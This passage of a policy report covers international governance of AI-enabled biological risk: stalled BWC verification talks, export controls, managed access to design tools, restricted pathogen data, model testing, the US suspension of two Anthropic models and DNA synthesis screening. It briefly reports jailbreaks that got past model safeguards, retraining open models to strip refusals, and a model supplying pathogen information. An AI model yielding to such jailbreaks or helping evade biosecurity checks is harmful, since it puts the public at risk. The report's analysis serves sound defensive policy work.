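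The group had 60 working days over four years, and the conference encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025. But its seventh session ended that December without a final report and with only about half of the draft agreed. By the end of the eighth session in February 2026, delegates had agreed on about 75% of the text, formally or informally, and after the ninth session that August the figure was 93.5%.

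These percentages overstate how close the group is to finishing, because they count words and the hardest points are still open. The agreement is also provisional, so no state has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted if the whole report fails. In August the chair set aside three of the most divisive subjects: the use of consensus in future bodies, the powers of the annual meeting of members, and economic and trade sanctions.

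Guthrie wrote before the August session that the Iranian and Russian delegations had objected in recent sessions. His daily notes show that the United States also objected on several points, with little or no support.

| Issue | Who objected, and to what | Position of others |
|---|---|---|
| Points already debated | Iran reopened them repeatedly in December 2025 | On some, no other delegation had shared its view |
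| Annual meeting of members | Russia opposed the rules on how observers take part | The meeting could not adopt its rules of procedure |
| Scope of verification | The United States wanted to focus it on Articles I and II | Many delegations wanted more articles covered, some of them Article X |
| Money for peaceful cooperation | The United States resisted funding from donors that are not member states | Every other speaker favoured a wider pool, which could include the EU |
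| Choice of scientific experts | The United States alone stayed out of a consensus on geographical and gender balance | Many delegations wanted the experts to come from a fair range of countries |
| Tianjin biosecurity guidelines for scientists | The United States proposed deleting the reference | China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge" |

Russia's objection has had the most visible effect outside the working group. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that the annual meeting opened and closed on 15 December 2025, after Russia repeated an objection it had made in the two previous years. The official report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) records no consensus on the programme of work or the rules of procedure. Since 2022 these meetings have done little beyond making the formal decisions needed to hold the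 next year's sessions.

If the working group does agree, members will get two new bodies. One would promote peaceful cooperation and have a fund for projects. The other would give scientific advice through a committee of up to 25 experts, and could set up temporary groups on urgent subjects at 60 days' notice, or sooner if the experts agree. Its reporting powers draw on those of the chemical weapons treaty's scientific advisory board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). Agreement would create only another working group to discuss verification. Members still disagree over whether every measure must be legally binding, so inspections would still be years away.

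The final session is due on 7–11 December 2026, which leaves five working days for all the remaining work. The Tenth Review Conference is due in 2027, and members are supposed to set its dates at their annual meeting on 14–16 December 2026. The chair wants the conference to put some decisions into effect immediately because the following one is not until 2032.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask privately whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice. Governments could discuss how to investigate alleged attacks under that treaty without bargaining over Article X. But the Geneva Protocol does not ban possession, so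 it could not replace the BWC in dealing with a secret programme that has never used its weapons.

### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by building "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Fluegel, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, 2025). He also promised to meet international leaders about the project (NewsNation, *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules*, 2025). The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had opposed verification mechanisms for more than two decades.

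He didn't explain what the system would observe. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* points out that he spent less than two minutes on the subject, and that neither the White House nor the State Department released a written plan. American diplomats then scheduled a side event in Geneva for 15 December 2025 on "modern tools" for implementing and verifying the BWC. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, listed the event without naming any speakers. CBW Events' accounts of the 2026 sessions record American views on verification but no American text for an AI system.

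The White House may also lack the people to design one. It had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the Biden administration. By August 2026 it relied on a handful, including a junior research fellow without access to classified information and a part-time RAND employee, according to a Washington Post report cited in UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026).

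#### What such a system could do

AI could plausibly help analysts sort through more material than they can read, for example by comparing a country's annual BWC reports with its scientific publications, equipment purchases and satellite images and flagging discrepancies. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) notes that the negotiators of the protocol lacked today's open-source methods and microbial forensics, which traces where a microbe came from. It also finds a gap between what is technically possible and the views of member states. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes the traditional approach of pathogen lists and facility inspections as increasingly inadequate for the range of threats that AI and new biotechnology create. That is a good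 reason to look for new methods, but it doesn't show that AI can supply them.

False alarms would be a serious problem because secret weapons laboratories are rare. Suppose a system examines 10,000 laboratories, ten of which belong to weapons programmes. Even if it correctly flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 2% of the others, it produces nine real alarms and about 200 false ones, so more than 95% of the flagged laboratories are innocent. Human analysts could check the alarms privately, but a government that published them would make about 200 false accusations, and guilty states could cite those mistakes when denying the real cases.

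Even with better data, intent would still be hard to judge, because biodefence researchers, vaccine makers and weapons scientists may handle the same pathogens and use the same design tools. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton describes how hard this is even for an AI company that can read a user's messages. Anthropic tried to judge intent from the pathogen, the model's capability, and the user's country, institution and attempts to hide their identity or location. In one case its model still supplied information because the request was about weakening a pathogen, which has legitimate uses. A treaty system would usually have far less evidence of a government's intent.

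In *The INTENT Framework*, NTI proposes looking beyond direct proof of motive to indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Careless or secretive work could then raise concern even when nobody can show that its aim was a weapon, which would give governments grounds to act without making an accusation. But a government with a legitimate biodefence programme may also be secretive, and the framework could cast suspicion on it as well as on real violators.

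#### How governments and experts have responded

Other governments have had no detailed plan to accept or reject, so they have reacted instead to American positions in the talks. Many delegations resisted the proposal to concentrate on Articles I and II. In August, India asked that any verification apply to all members in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". That would be difficult if one member built the system and chose its data, and only that member could inspect its code.

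Fluegel urges BWC members to use the political opening instead of analysing the details. This has some merit, because by February 2026 delegates clearly agreed that the next Review Conference should create a group on compliance and verification. The United States disputed the group's scope but did not reject the whole idea. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers calls for an international agreement on AI-made biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The record of the verification talks supports his pessimism about new commitments, but governments could test AI on material they already share, such as the annual reports, without first negotiating a new treaty.

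### Resolution 1540 and people outside government

The BWC mainly regulates states. After the attacks of September 2001 and the exposure of a Pakistani-led network that sold nuclear technology, governments worried more about terrorists and smugglers. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. It binds every UN member, including the eight states outside the BWC.

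UN Security Council Resolution 1540 forbids governments from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must also pass and enforce laws against such efforts, secure related materials, and maintain border and export controls. "Related materials" include technology that could be used to design or make these weapons, if it is covered by a treaty, an export-control arrangement or a national list. A government could therefore add a dangerous biological design tool to its national list and treat controlling it as part of its duties under the resolution, but the resolution doesn't require it to do so.

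The Security Council committee for Resolution 1540 collects reports and arranges help for countries that need it, under a mandate that runs until 2032. It does not inspect laboratories or punish governments that do nothing. The resolution requires countries to keep weapons from non-state actors, so it adds little against a government's own weapons programme. Its main value for AI is that it binds every country, so a government that ignores it is failing to meet an existing obligation.

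### The Australia Group and its lists

The Australia Group is an informal group of governments that coordinate export licences for materials and equipment that could be used to make chemical or biological weapons. It began in 1985, after investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and had bought ingredients from Western companies. The group has 43 members, including the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and, since 2018, India. China and Russia are not members, though both run their own export controls.

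Members agree on common lists, and each applies them through its own law. If one member refuses a licence, the others are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This "no undercut" rule is meant to stop a buyer from trying the next supplier, but the buyer can still go to a country outside the group. The group also has no legal power over its members.

The lists cover pathogens, toxins and equipment such as fermenters, along with some related technology and software. In 2021 members added software for DNA synthesisers and assemblers that can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. This entry applies to software for particular machines, although it brings the lists close to biological AI. As of 2025 the lists had no separate entry for an AI model's weights (its trained parameters).

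Adding a licence requirement for AI models would have a limited effect, because the group's controls exempt technology and software in the public domain. The exemption means scientists don't need a licence for every publication, but it also leaves lawfully published open-weight models outside export licensing. A licence requirement would work better for a private model that a company sells or shares with selected customers abroad.

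#### The charge of discrimination

States outside the group, including Iran, have long argued that it discriminates because a self-selected set of mostly rich countries decides who may buy technology that states agreed to share under Article X. Refusing a sale can hurt legitimate work, since a hospital or vaccine institute may lose access to equipment because of its country's government. The group's members answer that Article III obliges them to prevent transfers to weapons programmes, and that they refuse only a small share of applications.

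This dispute divided the BWC working group too. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the most contested issues of the August session. Some importing countries want a way to challenge a refused licence, while exporting countries want to keep the decision for themselves. Delegates agreed on one paragraph about restrictions by relying on what earlier Review Conferences had accepted, but part of the text remained unresolved.

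Both sides have a case, and AI makes the dispute harder to resolve. A country that cannot buy equipment may see limits on AI models as another way to keep it dependent. An exporter that cannot monitor how a foreign laboratory uses a model has more reason to refuse to supply it than to refuse a machine whose location it knows. An appeals process with stated reasons and deadlines might reduce mistaken refusals, but exporters would have to reveal some of their intelligence to make it fair.

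### States suspected of having weapons programmes

A government willing to lie can break all of these rules. The Soviet Union helped to draft the BWC, joined it, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Iraq also ran a secret programme, and after the 1991 Gulf War UN inspectors used powers that no BWC official has to uncover it.

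In its 2024 compliance report, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. It also judged that Iran had not abandoned its intention to research agents for offensive purposes. The department was concerned about Chinese work with possible weapons uses and could not determine whether China had eliminated its past programme. All four governments deny violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia and China make accusations about American military laboratories abroad, which the United States rejects.

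The evidence is stronger for some of these allegations than for others, but outsiders cannot easily tell which because much of the intelligence is secret. The State Department also represents a government whose rivals are among the accused. Without inspectors whom both sides accept, an exchange of denials can leave an accusation unresolved, whether or not it is true. In Geneva, Russia has proposed that members report their overseas military laboratories, which would address its complaint about the United States but not American suspicions about work inside Russia.

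#### Whether current rules fail against a state

*Without Global Governance, AI-Enabled Biodesign Tools Risk Dangerous Proliferation*, a position paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, argues that AI has made existing biosecurity frameworks "largely obsolete against a sophisticated state adversary". According to the paper, most safeguards are designed to stop terrorists and criminals. DNA suppliers, for example, compare orders with lists of known pathogens, but a state could use AI to design something that isn't on any list. The paper proposes that governments control access to the most powerful design tools through an international registry, which would rank models by risk and allow only vetted users to access the riskiest. It also proposes a reserve to share medical benefits fairly during an emergency.

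The paper is right that a state can evade controls designed for individuals, because it can make its own DNA, train its own staff and pay for years of failed experiments. But the BWC was written for states, and its ban doesn't depend on a list of agents, so "obsolete" describes the means of detecting violations better than it describes the law. The paper also says AI can create novel agents of "unprecedented precision and potency". The published phage experiment falls well short of that, since it produced relatives of a well-known virus that infects only bacteria.

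Its remedy has a weakness similar to the one it identifies, because a sophisticated state could train a design tool at home and never apply to the registry. Controlled access would still slow less capable states and make it harder for more capable ones to use the best foreign models. But it would probably need support from intelligence or inspections to work against a government with its own laboratories and AI developers.

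#### Whether belief in AI could revive state interest

Paxton argues that perceptions of AI may motivate states to seek biological weapons even if its real capabilities do not. Governments have had good reasons to avoid these weapons, which are slow and hard to control. Their interest depends on wider aims, such as security and prestige, which can change when a rival appears to be gaining an advantage.

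His example is China. American politicians and AI executives call for keeping the lead in AI and denying China its gains, while prominent voices claim that the technology might end humanity. Chinese leaders could see these statements together as a threat, whatever reassurances Washington offers. The political scientist Robert Jervis found that leaders tend to assume the worst of a rival and carry suspicion from one area into another. China might then conclude that the United States could use its advantage for biological weapons, and expand its research as a precaution. American officials would see that research and respond. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look aggressive to the other.

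Paxton's warning rests on theory, and he doesn't identify a government that has changed its plans because of AI. The Soviet case gives it some support. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly keeping its programme, although President Nixon had ended it in 1969.

If Paxton is right, restrictions on AI exports could have a drawback that their supporters overlook, because the excluded country may see them as preparation for a threat. Governments could lower that risk by explaining their biodefence research and inviting foreign scientists to see some of it. The US and China could also use their talks on AI for this purpose. Such reassurance is cheaper than an inspection system, but it works only as long as each side believes what the other chooses to show.

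## Can access to models and data be controlled across borders?

Export licences don't cover material that scientists have lawfully published, so controls on biological AI have to take effect before a model or dataset becomes public. A developer can check who uses a model, a government can restrict its training data, and testers can measure its capabilities before release. A country can do all of this at home, but each control weakens once someone abroad has a copy of the model or can build an equivalent.

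### Checking who uses a tool

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by NTI, is the most detailed plan for managed access to biological design tools. Under the framework, the developer first judges how far someone could misuse the tool, ideally with help from biosecurity experts, and gives it one of four risk levels. New experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature and an ability to work across many organisms all count towards a higher level.

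The level then determines who may have the tool and in what form. Downloading the full model gives the user its code, training data and weights. With online access, the user sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a host's computers.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
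| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Users who also give a reason and pass a closer identity check | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | Learns from high-risk pathogen genomes and new laboratory data on their variants | Users who also have a specific project that needs the tool | Users who also give a reason and pass a closer identity check |

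Above the lowest level, people who use a model online face lighter checks than people who download it, because the host can still supervise online users. Carter and Butchello would forbid users from sharing downloaded copies of tools at levels 3 and 4.

The developer, or a platform that hosts the tool, checks users. The lightest check confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. A closer check adds a video call or government identity document, and evidence, such as publications, that the person belongs to the scientific community. For a full copy of a level 4 tool, the developer would also examine grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the project. DNA suppliers often go further for their riskiest orders by asking for a biosafety officer's signature.

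Small university teams may struggle to keep such checks going when staff leave and grants end. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes making research institutions responsible for vetting and vouching for their own users. The tool's operator would screen the designs the tool produces and look for activity that doesn't fit the user's stated research. This saves developers work, but they have to trust institutions they can't inspect, some of them abroad.

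Parts of the system already exist. Google DeepMind gives anyone online access to a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. GISAID, a database of pathogen genomes, requires users to provide an institutional email address and agree to its terms. These examples show that registration can work in biology, but not that it stops a determined attacker. Carter and Butchello built their framework from interviews and a workshop with experts, so it has not been tested in practice either. In early 2026 Jaime Yassif of NTI said that the organisation would define the risk levels more precisely and help build a platform to demonstrate managed access.

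### Restricting the data from which a model learns

One developer interviewed by Carter and Butchello described a biological AI tool as a condensed form of its training data. If that is right, a government could limit what a tool can do by controlling a fairly small amount of data. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering.

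*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) brings together early evidence that withholding data from a model can limit its capabilities. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, trained without data on human viruses, performed poorly on tasks involving them. When some of the same researchers later retrained Evo 2 on human viruses, it improved on those tasks. This supports the link between data and capability, but it also shows that leaving data out of an open model gives limited protection while the data are public.

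Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name imitates the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales are unrelated.

| Level | Data in it | Condition of access | Examples of technical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures that teach a model the general patterns of viruses infecting animals, plants and other complex life | Managed access | Access logs, download limits |
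| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and virulence, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use | A trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | The same environment, with stricter identity and origin checks |

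In a trusted research environment, scientists send their code to the data, which never leave a protected computer system, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already does this for health records in England. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works for training large AI models, which would need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues also propose barring users from taking out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, because the weights can carry the dangerous capability.

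The restrictions would apply only to new data. Pathogen data already in public databases would stay there, which avoids disrupting existing research but still leaves model developers a lot of data to use. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. A scientist would classify a planned dataset before collecting it, a committee would review that decision by a fixed deadline, and the scientist could appeal. The rules would apply to private companies as well as scientists with public grants, and officials would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

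It is uncertain whether the levels draw the line in the right place. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence, to learn the most worrying capabilities. Yet several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. The researchers acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if large models can learn enough from sequences, many of which are already public.

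Data is in one respect easier to control than computing power or code, which are widely available. New measurements of dangerous viruses require specialised laboratories, trained staff and money, so fewer organisations can produce them. But those laboratories are in many countries, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their plan will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They take hope from the Human Genome Project, but its members agreed to publish data quickly, and getting rival countries to agree to withhold data is probably harder.

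### Testing a model before release

Developers do most of the biological testing of their own models. Some also give early access to outside groups such as SecureBio, or to government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Testers check what the model knows, how well it handles longer tasks and how easily a user can get past its safeguards.

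A useful test must also count the harmless questions that a model refuses, because otherwise a model that answered nothing would look perfectly safe. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents 542 expert-written items for measuring both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

No international rule specifies which test results require a developer to delay or cancel a release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a "High" rating requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating requires them during development. The company sets these thresholds and can change them. Britain's institute can report a problem to a developer or minister but has no legal power to block a release.

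Universities that build design tools often have no such policy and no biosecurity specialist. Carter and Butchello give developers at these universities a list of possible misuses and risk factors, based on the Global Risk Index, and connect the result directly to the access rules. A level 4 result would rule out open release and require the strictest checks on users, but it would not ban the tool. The assessment would still depend on the judgement of the developer, who may want to publish.

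### One tool and two countries

Suppose a university in country A builds a model that predicts how a human virus may change, so that vaccine makers can prepare. The training data include restricted laboratory measurements at BDL-3. The university's scientists obtain approval for this use and train the model inside a trusted research environment. Country A can enforce both requirements under its own law.

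Before release, the scientists and an outside tester assess the model. They rate it risk level 4 because it was trained on data from a high-risk virus and on new laboratory data. Again, country A needs nobody else's permission.

A vaccine laboratory in country B then asks for the tool. Carter and Butchello would let the laboratory download it for a specific project, but Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the weights inside the protected environment if the data are hazardous enough. If country A follows the stricter rule, the laboratory gets only online access. One of its scientists shows an identity document on a video call, points to publications and explains the research.

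The university can do these checks from abroad, but it can't easily find out whether the laboratory has a hidden military purpose or whether the scientist shares the account with others. An official in country B could confirm that the laboratory has a licence and supervision. If the university later notices suspicious requests, only country B's authorities can search the premises or question the staff. Without their help, the university can close the account, but it can't recover the designs that the laboratory already has.

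Country B's cooperation matters even more if its scientists never apply for the tool. If they can collect similar measurements at home without restrictions, they can train their own model and publish it. Country A can control access to its tool without help, but it can't keep the capability scarce unless country B and every other country able to produce such data agree to restrictions too.

### What an open release undoes

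If the university in country A published the weights, managed access would end immediately. Data restrictions would still have some value, because a model that never learned from certain data is weaker in that area, and anyone who wants to retrain it has to find the data first. Testing would help only before publication, and testers would have to estimate what a skilled person could do with the model after removing its filters and retraining it.

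In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering training data as an alternative to teaching a model to refuse. They removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities, and the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an agent that can search for documents might get round much of the protection. The experiment also does not show how well filtering works for much larger models.

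OpenAI used a similar filter for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Its researchers then retrained the larger model on biology to estimate the worst case. They reported that the retrained model stayed below the company's "High" threshold and added at most marginally to what other open models, several of them Chinese, could already do. This is a more demanding test than checking whether the original model refuses. But if releases are judged against what is already available, each new open model, from any country, makes the next one easier to justify.

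The evidence on Chinese open models is patchy. Kimi K2.5's weaker refusals on biological weapons fit an earlier result from CAISI, which is part of the US government. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. However, those requests covered misuse in general, and the US government competes with China.

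Some of the concern comes from within China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested Chinese and Western models in July 2025 and could not rule out that most of them needed stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. These findings are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about the newest models. The difference in refusals also matters less for open-weight models than for hosted chatbots, because a skilled user can retrain either country's open models to stop refusing.

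### Objections from open science and poorer countries

Many scientists object that restrictions make it harder to correct errors in research. Other teams need the code, data and weights to check a result or build on it, and most journals and many funders require authors to share them. Vague rules can also cause long delays. Bloomfield and colleagues describe access committees at the US National Institutes of Health that took months to handle requests for human genetic data, and some applicants considered their decisions arbitrary.

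Supporters of controls reply that the vast majority of biological data and most design tools would stay open. Reviewers could get full access to a restricted model, and other scientists could test it online. This answers the objection well for reviewers checking a published result, but less well for teams that want to examine how the model works and improve it. Fixed deadlines and appeals would help if governments pay for enough staff.

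Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that checks on whether users are legitimate favour people at famous, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A competent scientist may have few publications, no institutional email address and no colleague whom the developer recognises. Interviewees suggested flexible criteria, a human reviewer instead of automatic rejection, and free or cheap access.

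Carter and Butchello also argue that online access can be fairer than an open release, because the host provides the powerful computers and programmers that some laboratories lack and would need to make much use of a published model. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine funder, plans to try this with a platform for researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world, with access based on the risk of each dataset or tool.

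The argument holds only if the service is affordable and its host is reliable. One interviewee said foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government. An international host would ease that worry. Another interviewee said some scientists fear that identifying themselves could expose their research to funding cuts or intimidation. Countries that already regard export controls as discriminatory would also want a say in who controls access.

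### National rules that reach abroad

#### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, requires signatories to always assess four categories of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Meta declined to sign the code, but the law still applies to it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

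The Act has much less effect on biological design tools. Some large biological models could count as general-purpose, but the European Commission's guidelines focus on models that generate text, speech, images or video. Training Evo 2 also took well below 10²⁵ operations. The Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. The developer of a foreign chatbot can therefore have to carry out strict biological testing in Europe when the developer of a specialised genome model does not.

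China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee first issued in 2024, advises developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets. Version 2.0, from September 2025, lists loss of control over knowledge of such weapons as a risk. American and British researchers make a similar case for filtering data, so the two sides have some common ground. But the framework is guidance and has no penalties of its own. If Chinese developers follow it, foreign users of their open models benefit too. Outsiders can't confirm that developers are following it, however, unless they can inspect the training data.

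#### The American suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to GovConWire.

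LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that earlier American export controls had concentrated on the chips and tools behind AI. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export control powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Officials were concerned about cybersecurity rather than biology. They believed that users could bypass a safeguard meant to limit Fable 5's help with finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

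*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that the government first let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. Neither side explained what technical changes had satisfied officials, according to *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026). Critics cited in the same article said the shutdown had given Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 after a similar request, but warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

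The suspension shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model from the whole world within hours, without any other country's consent. It could not do this with an open-weight model. A nationality rule would be a poor way to prevent biological misuse, because it would shut out a vetted vaccine researcher from Kenya but admit an American with harmful intentions. Carter and Butchello's checks on identity, affiliation and purpose are better suited to the risk, though they take longer. The suspension also gives foreign laboratories a reason to keep an open model as a backup, which makes managed access less appealing.

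#### The British AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain has chosen to build defences with foreign companies' models. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, describes an independent non-profit that will speed up work on vaccines and treatments and try to detect biological threats earlier. It will share its research with partners in Britain and abroad, but the government has announced no role for it in licensing models or deciding who may use them. The AI Security Institute remains responsible for testing models and received another £120 million in the same set of announcements, according to Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

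OpenAI and Anthropic are providing their share of the lab's funding, up to £200 million, as credits and model access instead of cash, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI promises £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promises up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The value of these contributions depends on how much the lab uses the models and on the prices the companies set.

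The lab also depends on the US government, because an order like the one in June could cut British scientists off from the American models in the middle of an outbreak. Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide its own biological models as a partial alternative. A firmer safeguard would be an American commitment to exempt vetted foreign biodefence laboratories from any future suspension.

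## Could screening of DNA orders work as an international rule?

A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer designed the sequence with a licensed American model, a retrained Chinese one or no AI at all. Synthesis screening is therefore one of the few controls that still work after a developer has published a model's weights. It would work as an international rule only if suppliers in many countries applied similar checks and kept their screening software up to date.

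### How a supplier checks an order

When a laboratory orders a gene, the supplier's software compares the sequence, one short stretch at a time, with databases of genes from known organisms. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that, under the 2024 US framework, a stretch was a "sequence of concern" if its closest match came from a pathogen or toxin on a federal control list. For foreign orders, suppliers used the list of goods that need an American export licence. A stretch did not count if an identical one also occurred in an unregulated organism. This exception kept many harmless orders from being flagged, because dangerous microbes share much of their genetic sequence with harmless relatives.

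The framework began with stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. The newest American policy covers every order of 50 nucleotides or more. A lower threshold leaves less material unchecked but produces more false alarms, because short stretches more often resemble one another by chance.

The supplier also checks the customer. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the preparedness office of the US health department, recommends verifying everyone who will receive a sequence of concern, including its end users. It also recommends that they all keep records when they pass the material on. ChinaTalk considers the customer check harder than the sequence check. A vaccine laboratory and an attacker might order the same gene, and the supplier can then distinguish them only by their identity and purpose.

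Software can't settle the doubtful cases, so an employee trained in biology examines the flagged sequence and may ask the customer to describe the project or show approval from a biosafety officer. The supplier then ships, holds or refuses the order, and may report it to the authorities.

Finally, the supplier keeps a record of what it made and for whom. If something dangerous gets past the first check, investigators can trace it to its source. Records also help when a customer's orders look harmless one by one but not together.

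### Why screening has so much support

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking the US Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), it was published on 3 June and its main organisers were two American think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). The signatories listed in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) also include executives of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, former national security officials, and Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of claims about AI.

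Those signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is, so the letter calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" and argues that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. The suppliers' support is more telling than the AI executives', because suppliers would have to do the screening. But a law would also protect suppliers from cheaper rivals if they already screen.

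Screening also delays research very little. ChinaTalk points out that ordering DNA takes days but developing a drug takes years, most of them spent on failed experiments, animal studies, clinical trials and regulatory review. A customer whose order is wrongly flagged may still lose a week or two, which matters more during an outbreak.

The diplomatic argument rests on ChinaTalk's distinction between contingent and demonstrated cooperation. Contingent cooperation, such as arms control, works only if both sides act together. In demonstrated cooperation, each government does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other evidence of it. Screening is demonstrated cooperation because China is safer if Chinese suppliers screen, whatever American suppliers do. That removes the main obstacle to starting, and experts from both countries have already called for mandatory screening. Some agreement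 is still needed, since customers refused in one country can try another.

A common rule would also be easier to check than a ban on weapons research. Testers can place trial orders and see whether the supplier blocks them, without entering a laboratory or judging a government's intentions. Testing a supplier in another country would require that country's permission or a testing body that both governments trust.

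### The voluntary system and its Chinese members

Companies began screening long before governments asked them to. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, which showed that the technology was dual-use. By the middle of that decade, private groups had developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2009, suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members commit to screening gene orders and customers under a shared protocol.

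Two of the largest Chinese-linked suppliers belong to the consortium. GenScript, which has large operations in Nanjing and New Jersey, was a founding member, and BGI joined in 2017. Their membership shows that Chinese companies can accept the same commitments as American ones without a treaty. But the consortium has no authority over companies that don't join, and its members largely vouch for their own compliance.

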